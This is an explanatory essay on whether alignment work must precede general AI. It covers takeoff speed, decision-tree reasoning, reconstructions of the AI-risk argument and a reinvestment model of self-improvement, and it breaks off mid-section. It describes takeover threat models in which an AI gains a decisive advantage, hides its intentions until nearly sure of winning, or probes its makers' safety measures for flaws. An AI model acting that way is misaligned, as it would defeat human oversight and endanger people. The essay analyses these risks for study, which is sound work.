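# The argument that alignment must come before general AI: its premises and its critics

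## What are takeoff, alignment and a decision tree?

Proponents of the argument that alignment must come before general AI reason that if an AI system reaches human level and then improves itself quickly, people will have little time to correct its aims. They think the outcome is then unlikely to be good unless researchers have already learned how to give such a system the right aims, and they conclude that doing alignment research in advance is the only viable path. The argument can be drawn as a decision tree, a diagram of choices, chance events and outcomes, and it needs six premises, about speed, goals, power, timing, tractability and exclusivity. Several of its terms have more than one meaning in the literature, and people who seem to disagree about the conclusion sometimes disagree only about the words.

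### General AI and alignment

General AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can do. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) similarly defines it as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Neither definition specifies how many tasks are enough. The researcher Tobias Baumann distrusts thresholds such as "human-level" because he expects AI to surpass people in some domains well before others, so there may be no single point at which it reaches human level.

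Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Authors writing between about 2000 and 2014 often called the goal "Friendly AI". Alignment is separate from capability. Everitt and his co-authors use a definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which doesn't specify the goals. A system could therefore be extremely capable and badly misaligned. The definition of alignment is also somewhat loose, since a system might meet it by faithfully serving a maker whom everyone else has good reason to fear.

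Everitt and colleagues list several problems in alignment research, including how to specify the right goals, how to build a system that keeps those goals as it changes, how to make it cooperate when people try to fix a mistake in its design (called corrigibility), and how to make its decisions understandable. Prior alignment work is the work researchers do on such problems before general AI exists.

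### Self-improvement and takeoff

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* Meeting that condition is the alignment problem.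 Good's essay nevertheless opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he was not arguing for delay.

Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ on how much of the research the AI must do by itself. The AI company Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says it has not reached that point. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, asks whether the term also covers a process in which AI speeds up the whole but humans still do some of the steps. If it does, he thinks recursive self-improvement already exists. He also describes an intermediate case in which people only supply hardware and approve proposals, and may end up approving proposals they no longer understand.

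Takeoff is the rise of AI from about human level to far beyond it. *AI Takeoff*, a wiki page on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this debate, puts the far end at a system capable enough to control the fate of civilization. The speed of that rise is a separate question from when general AI will arrive, and someone can hold any view about the date and still expect a slow takeoff. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* says that a decade ago people argued over whether general AI was a century or only twenty years off, whereas now even people relatively sceptical of the danger often expect it within five or ten years.

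A fast takeoff (also "hard takeoff" or "foom") is a rise in AI capability from about human level to far beyond it in minutes to months. A slow, or soft, takeoff takes years or decades. Authors use different cutoffs.

| Whose definition | Slow | In between | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | years or decades | – | minutes, days or months |
| Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) | decades or centuries | months or years | minutes to days |
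| Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher | world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year | – | no four-year doubling comes first |

A rise that takes six months is fast on the LessWrong page and moderate for Bostrom. Christiano's slow takeoff would still feel quick to anyone living through it, because an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) collects these definitions and several more, and includes an objection to measuring takeoff in calendar time. Some researchers would rather measure it against the work needed to align the systems. That is harder to do, but it suits this argument better, because a two-year takeoff is short if alignment needs ten years of work and comfortable if it needs six months.

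A takeoff can also be fast without being concentrated in one project. The economist Robin Hanson thinks AI could make the world economy double in a matter of months, but he rejects "foom" because he expects the gains to come from many projects at roughly similar levels, with none outstripping the rest of the world.

Nor does a fast takeoff have to come from one system rewriting itself. Bostrom's own model, as the reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, is a simple ratio:

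rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. More optimization power or less recalcitrance makes the system's intelligence rise faster. For example, the owners might buy many times more hardware, investors and engineers might join the project once the system reaches human level, or the system might read everything people have written. One commenter on the post doubted that such easy gains would still be available by then, since developers would presumably have used cheap hardware and available text to reach human level. This looks right for text, at least, since developers already train language models on vast amounts of it.

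Self-improvement increases the numerator of the ratio. Bostrom calls the point beyond which a system's own actions drive most of its further improvement the "crossover". The post uses Google to illustrate how far a system can be from that point. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so they make the next one about 1.0005 times as fast, which is far too small a gain for an explosion. If Google's products did nearly all the work of its staff, the same 10% gain would make the company almost 10% more productive, and self-improvement would start to matter.

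The important factor is therefore the share of its own inputs that a project produces, and that share can grow without any single system at the centre. Eric Drexler, who expects advanced AI to take the form of many specialised services, describes a continuum from the entire world working to improve a system to a lone system improving only itself. AI research could become largely automatic somewhere in the middle. Barnett notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the hard-takeoff view, later suggested that recursive self-improvement was not necessary for a hard takeoff.

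### How to compute a decision tree

A decision tree runs from left to right in order of time. At a choice node, somebody picks a branch. At a chance node, each branch has a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Every path ends in an outcome that has a value.

Suppose a homeowner is deciding whether to insure a house against fire for the coming year. In this invented example, full cover costs $900 and the chance of a fire is 1%. A fire has a 20% chance of destroying the house, a loss of $300,000, and an 80% chance of doing $20,000 of damage.

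The 20% is a conditional probability: the probability of destruction *given* a fire. To find the probability that both happen, one multiplies.

P(fire and destruction) = P(fire) × P(destruction | fire) = 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002

The vertical bar means "given". The owner's risk of losing the house this year is 1 in 500, and mistaking the 20% for that risk would overstate it a hundredfold. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI. "Catastrophe is nearly certain if takeoff is fast" is a conditional claim, which a person can accept while thinking a fast takeoff improbable. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, guards against this mistake by putting a bar after each later premise of his argument, followed by the numbers of the premises it assumes.

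The expected value of a chance node is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The calculation for the owner without insurance is below.

| Path | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fire | 0.99 | $0 | $0 |
| Fire, house damaged | 0.008 | $20,000 | $160 |
| Fire, house destroyed | 0.002 | $300,000 | $600 |
| Expected loss | | | $760 |

Insurance costs $900 for certain, so an owner who cares only about the average financial loss should go without it. Most owners buy it anyway, which is reasonable because losing one's home may be more than 300,000 times as bad as losing a dollar. The tree should use a figure for how bad the outcome is, whatever its price. If the owner counts destruction as equivalent to losing $500,000, that row contributes $1,000, the expected loss rises to $1,160, and insurance becomes the better choice, even though the probabilities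 haven't changed. When one of the outcomes is the end of humanity, the value somebody puts on it can easily outweigh everything else in the tree.

One solves longer trees the same way, working from right to left and replacing each chance node with its expected value and each choice node with its best branch, until only the first choice remains. The order of the nodes matters as much as the numbers. The owner has to choose before knowing whether there will be a fire, because no insurer covers a house that is already burning. The argument for prior alignment work likewise places the choice before the takeoff. Whether people could still do the work once takeoff has begun is one of the points in dispute.

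### Useful, best and only

Three claims about alignment work are easy to confuse: that it is useful, that it is the best use of the next unit of effort, and that it is the only thing that can work. The house example illustrates the differences if the owner has a third option, an alarm system that costs $200 a year and cuts the chance that a fire destroys the house from 20% to 5%. Counting destruction as $500,000 again, the expected loss from fire falls to $440 ($250 from destruction and $190 from lesser damage). Adding the cost of the alarm brings the total to $640, compared with $1,160 for doing nothing and $900 for insurance.

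Insurance is better than doing nothing, but the alarm is the better buy. An owner who had never heard of alarms would have drawn a tree with two branches and might have concluded that insurance was the only protection. The best next purchase also depends on what the owner has already bought. Once the alarm is in, it makes no sense to pay $900 for insurance to remove a remaining expected loss of $440.

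It is easy to show that alignment work is useful. Everitt and colleagues compare it to requiring earthquake-safe buildings in a city where an earthquake is fairly unlikely. The comparison is fair, and it justifies taking some precautions. But it doesn't show that safe buildings are a better use of resources than, say, evacuation plans, let alone that they are the only way to save lives.

Showing that alignment work is the best use of the next unit of effort requires comparing it with the alternatives, not just estimating the danger. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He says he is not addressing which interventions could lower the risk or how they compare with work on other problems, so someone could accept his figure, or one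 five times higher, and still spend the next dollar on something else.

The claim that only alignment work can succeed is much stronger, because it requires every other branch of the tree, including those nobody has thought to draw, to lead almost certainly to a bad outcome. Even this would not prove that alignment deserves more effort. More effort would change nothing if alignment were hopeless too, or if it already had all the people it could use.

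People also tend to confuse "only" with "necessary". In October 2026 Conitzer took part in a working group, at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, that tried to specify when it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The participants filled a spreadsheet with conditions, from reducing cyber vulnerabilities to a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems, because they thought several were probably necessary at once. If they were right, alignment is necessary for a good outcome but not sufficient.

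### Where the argument comes from

The argument goes back to Good's essay. The Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, did the most to make it known in the 2000s. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) begins with Good's paragraph, and MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* uses it to explain the idea. Self-improving AI was a thought experiment for most of the time since Good wrote, but OpenAI and Anthropic now work towards it while warning of its dangers, as Perrigo describes in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (2026). The evaluation group METR finds that Anthropic's models have improved on certain tasks about twice as fast this year as in earlier years, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Anyone who thinks alignment must come first therefore has to ask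 how much time is left to achieve it.

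## What exactly does the argument say?

The written versions of the argument differ in their conclusions as well as their premises. Some authors conclude that catastrophe is coming, others that it is coming unless somebody does alignment work first, and others that nobody should build general AI at all. All three conclusions differ from the claim that alignment research is the only viable path.

### Two attempts to list the premises

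Ben Goertzel builds general AI systems and once held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute. In 2010, in an essay on the website of IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), he complained that he had not seen a clear logical argument for the institute's central fear anywhere, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. He named the fear the "Scary Idea": anyone who pushes towards advanced general AI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, is highly likely to bring about the end of the human race. He then built the argument himself, from four ingredients he had picked up in discussions and online:

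1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon drift into having little or no respect for them.
3. Once general AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff is highly likely to produce a system with no respect for people's right to exist, unless the system that started it had a provably friendly design.

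Goertzel thought this made sense for anyone who accepted the premises, but he didn't accept them. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but wasn't convinced, because enough intelligence might bring with it a sense of connection to other beings. He doubted that human values are fragile, because they have changed a great deal over time and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, though he couldn't estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely before some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected fairly gradual progress up to that point. He had no firm view on how likely a hard takeoff would be to turn out well if it started from a system that was apparently but not provably friendly. He thought this would depend on features that he expected researchers to discover by experimenting with early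 systems.

His general complaint was that showing that something scary is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. This is a good objection to the premise about random minds in particular. Engineers don't pick AI systems at random but design them to be useful to people, so we can learn little about these systems from the odds for a random mind. For them, the argument depends on the claim that nearly right values aren't good enough.

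Two years later, Goertzel discussed goals again with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). They agreed that general AI is likely this century, that it could be an existential risk, and that a good result will take careful effort. Goertzel's own definition of intelligence, like the one Everitt and his co-authors use, does not specify the goal, so it could even be turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He still felt that this would be a stupid goal. Muehlhauser replied that it is stupid only by the standards of someone who wants other things, and that an agent that did want it could pursue it very intelligently. Muehlhauser seems right, because Goertzel had already separated goals from intelligence in his own work and offered only an intuition against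 doing so. But this shows only that a highly capable system *could* have such a goal, not that developers are likely to build one.

Goertzel also doubted that the proposed remedy would work. A proof of safety would depend on current physics, which physicists may revise. Nobody knows how to turn "friendly" into a precise mathematical goal, and he suspected that any system able to run on realistic hardware would be unpredictable to some degree. If he is right and only a proof will do, then prior alignment work can't prevent a disaster either. An argument for alignment research therefore has to set a lower standard than proof.

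In 2012 a LessWrong user called utilitymonster responded to the general complaint about clarity with a post titled *What is the best compact formalization of the argument for AI risk*. The post relies on the idea of a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to impose its aims on everyone else. In slightly simplified words, it runs as follows:

1. At some point the most powerful AI will rise very quickly from a harmless level to superintelligence.
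2. This AI will maximize a goal function, which is to say that it will push some goal as far as it can.
3. Such an AI will gain a decisive advantage unless people use adequate controls.
4. People will not use adequate controls.
5. Therefore the AI will have a decisive advantage.
6. An AI with a decisive advantage will ruin civilization unless its goals stably match ours.
7. Its goals will not match ours unless the first team to build it makes adequate preparations.
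8. Therefore the AI will ruin civilization soon after takeoff unless that team makes adequate preparations.
9. The team will fail to make them.
10. Therefore the AI will ruin civilization soon after takeoff.

Lines 5, 8 and 10 follow from the lines above them, so anyone who rejects the final conclusion has to reject at least one of the other seven lines.

Line 8, "ruin unless the team prepares", gives people a reason to prepare. Line 10 simply forecasts ruin, which is a reason not to bother if the team is bound to fail whatever anyone does. Someone who wants to recommend alignment research can therefore use line 9 only as a claim that the team will fail unless people change something. One commenter preferred a shorter version that simply asserts that the AI will not have closely matching goals. This version is tidier, but it omits the work that was supposed to prevent ruin.

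The word "adequate" is also a problem. If preparations count as adequate only when they produce an AI whose goals match ours, line 7 is true by definition, and nobody can learn from it how much work would be enough, or whether any amount would be.

Another commenter offered a version with only three premises, using the philosopher David Chalmers's term "AI++" for an AI far more intelligent than humans. The premises are that AI++ will arrive before too long, that it will ruin human civilization if its goals differ significantly from that civilization's, and that its goals will differ significantly without a massive effort. It follows that without such an effort we are in serious trouble. This version has no premise about the speed of takeoff, so someone who expects a slow takeoff could accept all of it and still think misaligned AI extremely dangerous. Speed matters because it affects whether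 the effort has to come before general AI.

### Putting numbers in a tree

In April 2012, Muehlhauser instead drew a probability tree as part of his series *AI Risk and Opportunity*. The tree starts by branching on which of five transformative events would come first.

| What comes first | Probability |
|---|---|
| Friendly AI | 0.01 |
| Unfriendly AI | 0.52 |
| Whole brain emulation (a working software copy of a human brain) | 0.07 |
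| Doom from some other cause | 0.35 |
| Something else | 0.05 |

Muehlhauser gave these numbers only for illustration, so the 52% is not his forecast. He assigned a value to only one outcome, doom, and set it at zero.

He also sketched how the tree could be extended. On one branch, a private actor who cares about safety spends $30 billion or more on brain emulation within 30 years. This might create a small chance that the actor achieves emulation before any government, makes software copies of alignment researchers, and has them solve the problem before anyone builds an unfriendly AI. One reader noticed that the probabilities on this part of the tree were conditioned incorrectly. The chances of the various outcomes given the private push should add up to 1, and so should the chances given no push.

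Muehlhauser worried that "putting so many made-up probabilities into a probability tree" might not help much, though he wasn't sure. He also pointed out that trees become enormous as one adds variables. With more resources, he would have used an influence diagram, a graph of which uncertain quantities and decisions affect which others, and he mentioned Analytica as software for building one. A later project used Analytica to model the debates about AI risk, with nodes for the main hypotheses and points of dispute. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, one instalment of the project's write-up, covers the speed of takeoff.

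The inputs are still made up, even with better software. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, observes that there is fortunately little empirical evidence on catastrophic risk from AI, so experts mostly guess. He suggests that policymakes use tools for handling uncertainty other than asking for a probability. He gives the example of rolling a die after seeing only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from 1 in 6 to 4 in 6, depending on the unseen sides, and a single figure in between would hide how little the person knows. The probabilities in an argument about takeoff are at least as uncertain. They are best treated as ranges, or as hypothetical values for checking whether a conclusion follows.

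A tree can be useful even if its numbers are poor, because drawing it makes people list the possibilities and helps them notice a missing one. Muehlhauser's simple tree has no node for takeoff speed. It also has no choice node, so it can't be used to compare actions. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) presents a more elaborate successor, made by Herrington and colleagues at the research programme AI Safety Camp. On its website, users enter their own probabilities for different threats, such as those from a single AI or from several, and the site works out which of their disagreements with another user matter most. A commenter pointed out that this tree also has no question about takeoff speed, and none about how likely governments are to take the risk of extinction seriously.

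A comment on Muehlhauser's series comes closer to the structure of the argument. The commenter, who had worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group, recalled his colleagues' estimates for a chain of statements that included "if AI then FOOM" (a fast takeoff) and "if FOOM then DOOM". Each estimate was between 20% and 80%, and he thought they multiplied out to 10–20%. He was going from memory and couldn't find the figures, so they are weak evidence of what the group believed. The chain separates the chance of a fast takeoff from the chance of disaster given one, but it leaves out what people do beforehand. The probability of "if FOOM then DOOM" could depend on whether people had spent decades on alignment or ignored it.

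### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Caplan

In 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan challenged people who worry about a particular disaster to explain why it frightens them so much more than others. Yudkowsky (2016) answered with four claims about unfriendly AI and asked Caplan which he denied. Caplan replied to each one.

| Yudkowsky's claim | Caplan's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Orthogonality: intelligence can serve almost any goal, so AI is not automatically nice. | Agrees that AI is not automatically nice, and finds the rest too full of jargon to be sure. |
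| 2. Instrumental convergence: an AI need not hate people to harm them, because very different goals give it the same reasons to gain resources, improve itself and hide its intentions. | Agrees. |
| 3. Rapid capability gain: in scenarios that are more plausible than not, AI could gain capability very quickly, end up far ahead, or both. | Disagrees "in spirit", and thinks Hanson won his debate with Yudkowsky about foom. |
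| 4. Unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem to solve. | Disagrees, because "not automatically nice" is a flimsy reason to worry. |

Yudkowsky's standard example for the second claim is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It doesn't hate people, but they are made of atoms that it could use. It would behave well until it was nearly certain of winning.

He expects the problem to be hard as well as important, and he used three comparisons to explain why. Superhuman intelligence would put far more stress on a design than ordinary software does, much as a rocket faces stresses that a bridge doesn't. Engineers can't repair a space probe on its way to Neptune, so the design has to be right the first time, even though tests on Earth don't fully reproduce the conditions of the journey. Cryptographers have to assume that an intelligent opponent is searching for flaws, and a misaligned AI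 might search for flaws in its makers' safety measures. He added that developers' immediate incentives, such as keeping a self-driving car from hitting anyone, don't push them to solve these problems.

Caplan objected that hardly anything is automatically nice, least of all humanity. He thought the conclusion would follow only if Yudkowsky replaced the first claim with a stronger one, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found this plausible, but only because governments will build un-nice AIs on purpose, and he considered those no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist. He was even a little reassured by the thought of AIs playing a bigger part in nuclear politics, given how much human error and passion have mattered there.

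Caplan is right that "an AI can have any goal" does not imply "an AI will probably have a harmful goal". But he had also agreed to instrumental convergence, and, as one commenter noticed, that claim seems to imply that dangerous AIs would be easy to make by accident. If a great many goals give an AI a reason to take control of resources, developers could make a dangerous AI without wanting to. Yudkowsky asked him in the comments whether he believed that a paperclip maximizer would be harmless even if it were smarter than people, that it would never become much smarter than people, or that nobody would make one by accident. Caplan didn't answer, but his earlier replies suggest some mixture of the last two. If so, he and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about how fast AI would improve and how likely developers are to get a system's goals wrong.

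Another reader gave each of the four claims a 50% chance and multiplied them together to get about 6%. However, the fourth claim is meant to follow from the other three. If the inference is valid, the fourth claim has a probability of 1 given the first three, and the same method gives 12.5%. If it isn't valid, the next step is to find the missing premise.

Caplan also complained that there is some "possibility" of almost anything, and he wanted an unconditional probability with a date. Yudkowsky agreed that only probabilities matter but declined to forecast a year, saying that he seemed to be planning for somewhere between 8 and 40 years. He was much bolder about what would happen after AI reached human level. He said he would be pretty shocked if life as we know it were still going on two years after a system could pass as human in a one-hour conversation that tested every human ability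 a conversation can test.

The two men eventually made a bet, but it is a poor guide to what either believes about this. Caplan (2017) published the terms. He paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Caplan regarded it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which his $100 would double by then. Yudkowsky explained that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of human survival. He warned readers that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong opinion. Human survival until 2030 would not refute the argument either, because general AI and a fast takeoff might come later.

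The terms of the bet reveal an ambiguity in what counts as a good outcome. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. Yudkowsky said he actually cares about how the resources of the whole reachable universe are used. He would lose the bet if an AI left people alive on Earth but took everything else, even though that AI would have done most of what he fears.

Yudkowsky's conclusion is also weaker than the claim that only alignment research can help. He wrote that catastrophe is what to expect if people stay on the present track "and nothing else changes", and he listed several things that could prove him wrong, including a sharp change in how people act on the issue. His claim that AI will gain capability rapidly also allows that a deliberate effort to prevent this might succeed. *The Problem*, a later statement from MIRI, starts from similar premises but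 says that the main way to avoid catastrophe is not to build superintelligence, at least until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe. That MIRI now puts delay at the centre of its advice suggests that it does not see alignment research as the only viable path. One commenter, who disagrees with parts of the statement, thinks that its overall view relies on a very fast takeoff.

### A reference version

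To compare actions, the argument needs a formula in which the action appears. Let *a* be something people might do before general AI exists, such as paying for alignment research, delaying general AI, or making no special effort. Let *p* be the probability that takeoff is fast. *F(a)* is the chance of a good outcome if people do *a* and takeoff is fast, and *S(a)* is the chance of a good outcome if they do *a* and takeoff is slow. A good outcome is one in which humanity survives and keeps control of its own future. Then:

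P(good | a) = p·F(a) + (1 − p)·S(a)

The chance of a good outcome is the average of the chances under a fast and a slow takeoff, weighted by how likely each takeoff is. Suppose the two are equally likely and that, without special effort, the chance of a good outcome is 2% in a fast takeoff and 50% in a slow one. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.50, or 26%. These numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

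The argument that alignment is the only viable path needs six premises. The right-hand column of the table shows which step would fail without each one.

| Premise | Claim | Gap it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Once AI reaches about human level, a fast takeoff is likely. | From "a fast takeoff would be dangerous" to "we should plan for one" |
| Goals | Without prior alignment work, the AI will probably have aims that are disastrous for people if it achieves them. | From "an AI can have any goal" to "this AI will probably have a harmful one" |
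| Power | A fast takeoff will give the AI a decisive advantage. | From "the AI has harmful aims" to "nobody can stop it" |
| Timing | The alignment work cannot wait until takeoff has begun. | From "someone must align the AI" to "someone must do the work beforehand" |
| Tractability | Prior alignment work raises F noticeably. | From "the outlook is bad without the work" to "the work would improve it" |
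| Exclusivity | Nothing else raises F noticeably. | From "the work would help" to "only the work would help" |

The premises about goals and power must both hold for F to be low. A very powerful AI with good aims would not be a disaster, and people could switch off or contain a harmful AI that lacked great power. Timing matters because people might otherwise wait and correct the AI once they saw what was wrong with it. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, explains in its textbook that many safety methods rely on testing a system, finding problems and fixing them, whereas in a fast takeoff developers might get only one chance. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares this to driving. A car's stopping distance includes the distance it covers before the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes don't help if the driver has no time to press them.

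Goertzel's reconstruction, the ten-line version on LessWrong and Yudkowsky's claims all include premises about speed, goals, power and timing in some form. None includes tractability or exclusivity. The ten-line version comes closest, because in it ruin follows unless the first team prepares. That makes preparation necessary but doesn't show that it would work.

### Why a low chance of success is not enough

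Without the last two premises, the argument is that if takeoff is fast and no alignment work has been done beforehand, a good outcome is very unlikely, so prior alignment work is the only viable path. This doesn't follow, because the conclusion depends on how different actions would change F, and the premise is only that F is low when nobody does the work.

Suppose again that the chance of a fast takeoff is 50%, and that if takeoff is slow, the chance of a good outcome is 50% whatever anyone does.

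| Action | F | P(good) |
|---|---|---|
| No special effort | 2% | 26% |
| Prior alignment work | 3% | 26.5% |
| Delaying general AI | 20% | 35% |

The outlook without alignment work is as bleak as the argument requires, and the work raises F by half. But delay is far better in both columns. The 2% alone doesn't show this, because it is also compatible with alignment work raising F to 60% while delay achieves nothing, or with neither making any difference.

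Tractability is the claim that the figure in the second row is noticeably higher than 2%. This isn't guaranteed. One commenter on the LessWrong formalization suspected that a botched attempt at friendly AI could be more dangerous than a messy AI whose makers had never tried to make it friendly, because an AI with a slightly wrong idea of human welfare might kill people while trying to help them. In that case, the figure could even be below 2%.

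The claim that alignment is the only path covers the third row and any other row that could be added, so one good alternative would refute it. The more modest claim that alignment work is the best use of the next unit of effort would justify doing that work first and leave room for other paths.

A defender might reply that delay is really part of the alignment path, because it helps only by giving researchers more time to solve alignment. That may well be true, and if so, alignment is necessary for a good outcome. But people still have to choose between paying for research and working for a delay now, and delay does better in the table. Muehlhauser's privately funded brain emulation raises the same issue, because the first $30 billion goes into copying brains, and software copies of researchers solve alignment only at the end of the path. Classifying paths by what people do now is clearer,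 because otherwise "alignment is the only path" would mean only that any successful plan will include alignment somewhere.

Exclusivity also has to cover effects on p, not just on F. The formula holds p fixed, which is reasonable for alignment research if it has little effect on the speed of takeoff, but other actions might affect that speed directly. Yudkowsky granted that a deliberate effort could keep the rapid gain from happening, and a commenter on the LessWrong formalization argued that a sufficiently unified society could develop AI as slowly as it liked. For actions like these, p should be written p(a). Suppose a policy leaves F at 2% and S at 50% but cuts the chance of a fast takeoff from 50% to 30%. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.50, or 35.6%, slightly better than delay achieves in the table.

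## How likely is fast self-improvement?

In the formula above, p is the probability of a fast takeoff, and the speed premise is that p is high. Defending the premise requires showing that AI systems doing AI research would accelerate progress, and that the acceleration would be sharp enough for a takeoff within months. Good's famous paragraph is about acceleration and gives no timescale.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

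Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats fast self-improvement as a question of returns on investment, meaning how much research ability a system gets back for each unit it puts into improving itself.

He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies away if it leads to fewer. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. The growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. A return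 barely above one can therefore lead to slow growth or to disaster, depending on how long each round takes.

Yudkowsky describes three ways AI might develop. In a "fizzle", each gain in performance requires exponentially more computing power, and millions of AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one would. In a "combustion", each gain leads to a slightly larger one, as in the world economy over many decades, and AI raises economic growth gradually. In an "explosion", each gain leads to a much larger one within a short period, because a system can rewrite its own software, or buy or steal more hardware, without waiting for a new chip factory.

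Yudkowsky's evidence for the explosion comes partly from human evolution. Evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it did to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not become exponentially harder to produce. People have also never been able to use the gains from science to speed up their own neurons, whereas an AI could use such gains to speed up its own thinking. Yudkowsky admits that this version of the evolutionary argument is "incredibly oversimplified", though he thinks a more careful one leads to roughly the same conclusion. Even a careful version would be evidence only about the difficulty natural selection faced, and engineers improving software may face a quite different one. He proposed that each side write down its return curves so that others could check them against history.

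### A model of reinvestment

A simple curve of this kind makes software quality, S, depend on all the research that anyone has done so far, R, raised to some power r:

S = R^r

Here S measures software efficiency, so doubling S halves the computing power needed for the same work. Suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of computers is fixed. The speed of research is then proportional to S, because doubling S lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers.

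To double S, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous one, but the AI now works twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the length of each doubling compared with the last:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, even though AI is doing all the work. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the last and 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.8, each takes 2.38 times as much research and 1.19 times as long.

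The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months, which is close to the present pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, which means it doubles about every seven and a half months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Months for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Months until S runs away |
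|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 147.7 | never |
| 1 | 1 | 60.0 | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 37.7 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 19.8 | 20.5 |

S "runs away" when doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. For r = 1.2, the doublings take 6 months, then 5.3, then 4.8, each about 0.891 times as long as the last, and the whole series adds up to 6 / (1 − 0.891), or about 55 months. Progress accelerates from the start, but software still takes more than three years to become a thousand times as efficient. A doubling doesn't get as short as a week until software is about 300 million times as efficient as at the start, and it might well hit some limit before then.

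There is a limit to how much a larger r can shorten the process. However large r is, each doubling takes more than half as long as the last, so the whole process takes more than twice as long as the first doubling, or over a year in this example. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that self-improvement, once past its critical point, would reach superintelligence in "weeks or less". In this model, S can run away in weeks only if the first doubling takes less than half that time.

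That could happen if general AI arrives with a large and sudden boost to research. Suppose a company starts running many copies of its new system and research speeds up tenfold overnight. The first doubling then takes 18 days, and the 55 months shrink to five and a half. The speed premise therefore depends at least as much on the size of this boost as on r. The boost would be small if AI were already doing most of the research by the time it reached human level, because little would be left to automate.

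### How short can a round of improvement be?

The model treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, an AI has to finish some improvement before anyone can benefit from it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time that one round of improvement takes the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether runaway growth is possible.

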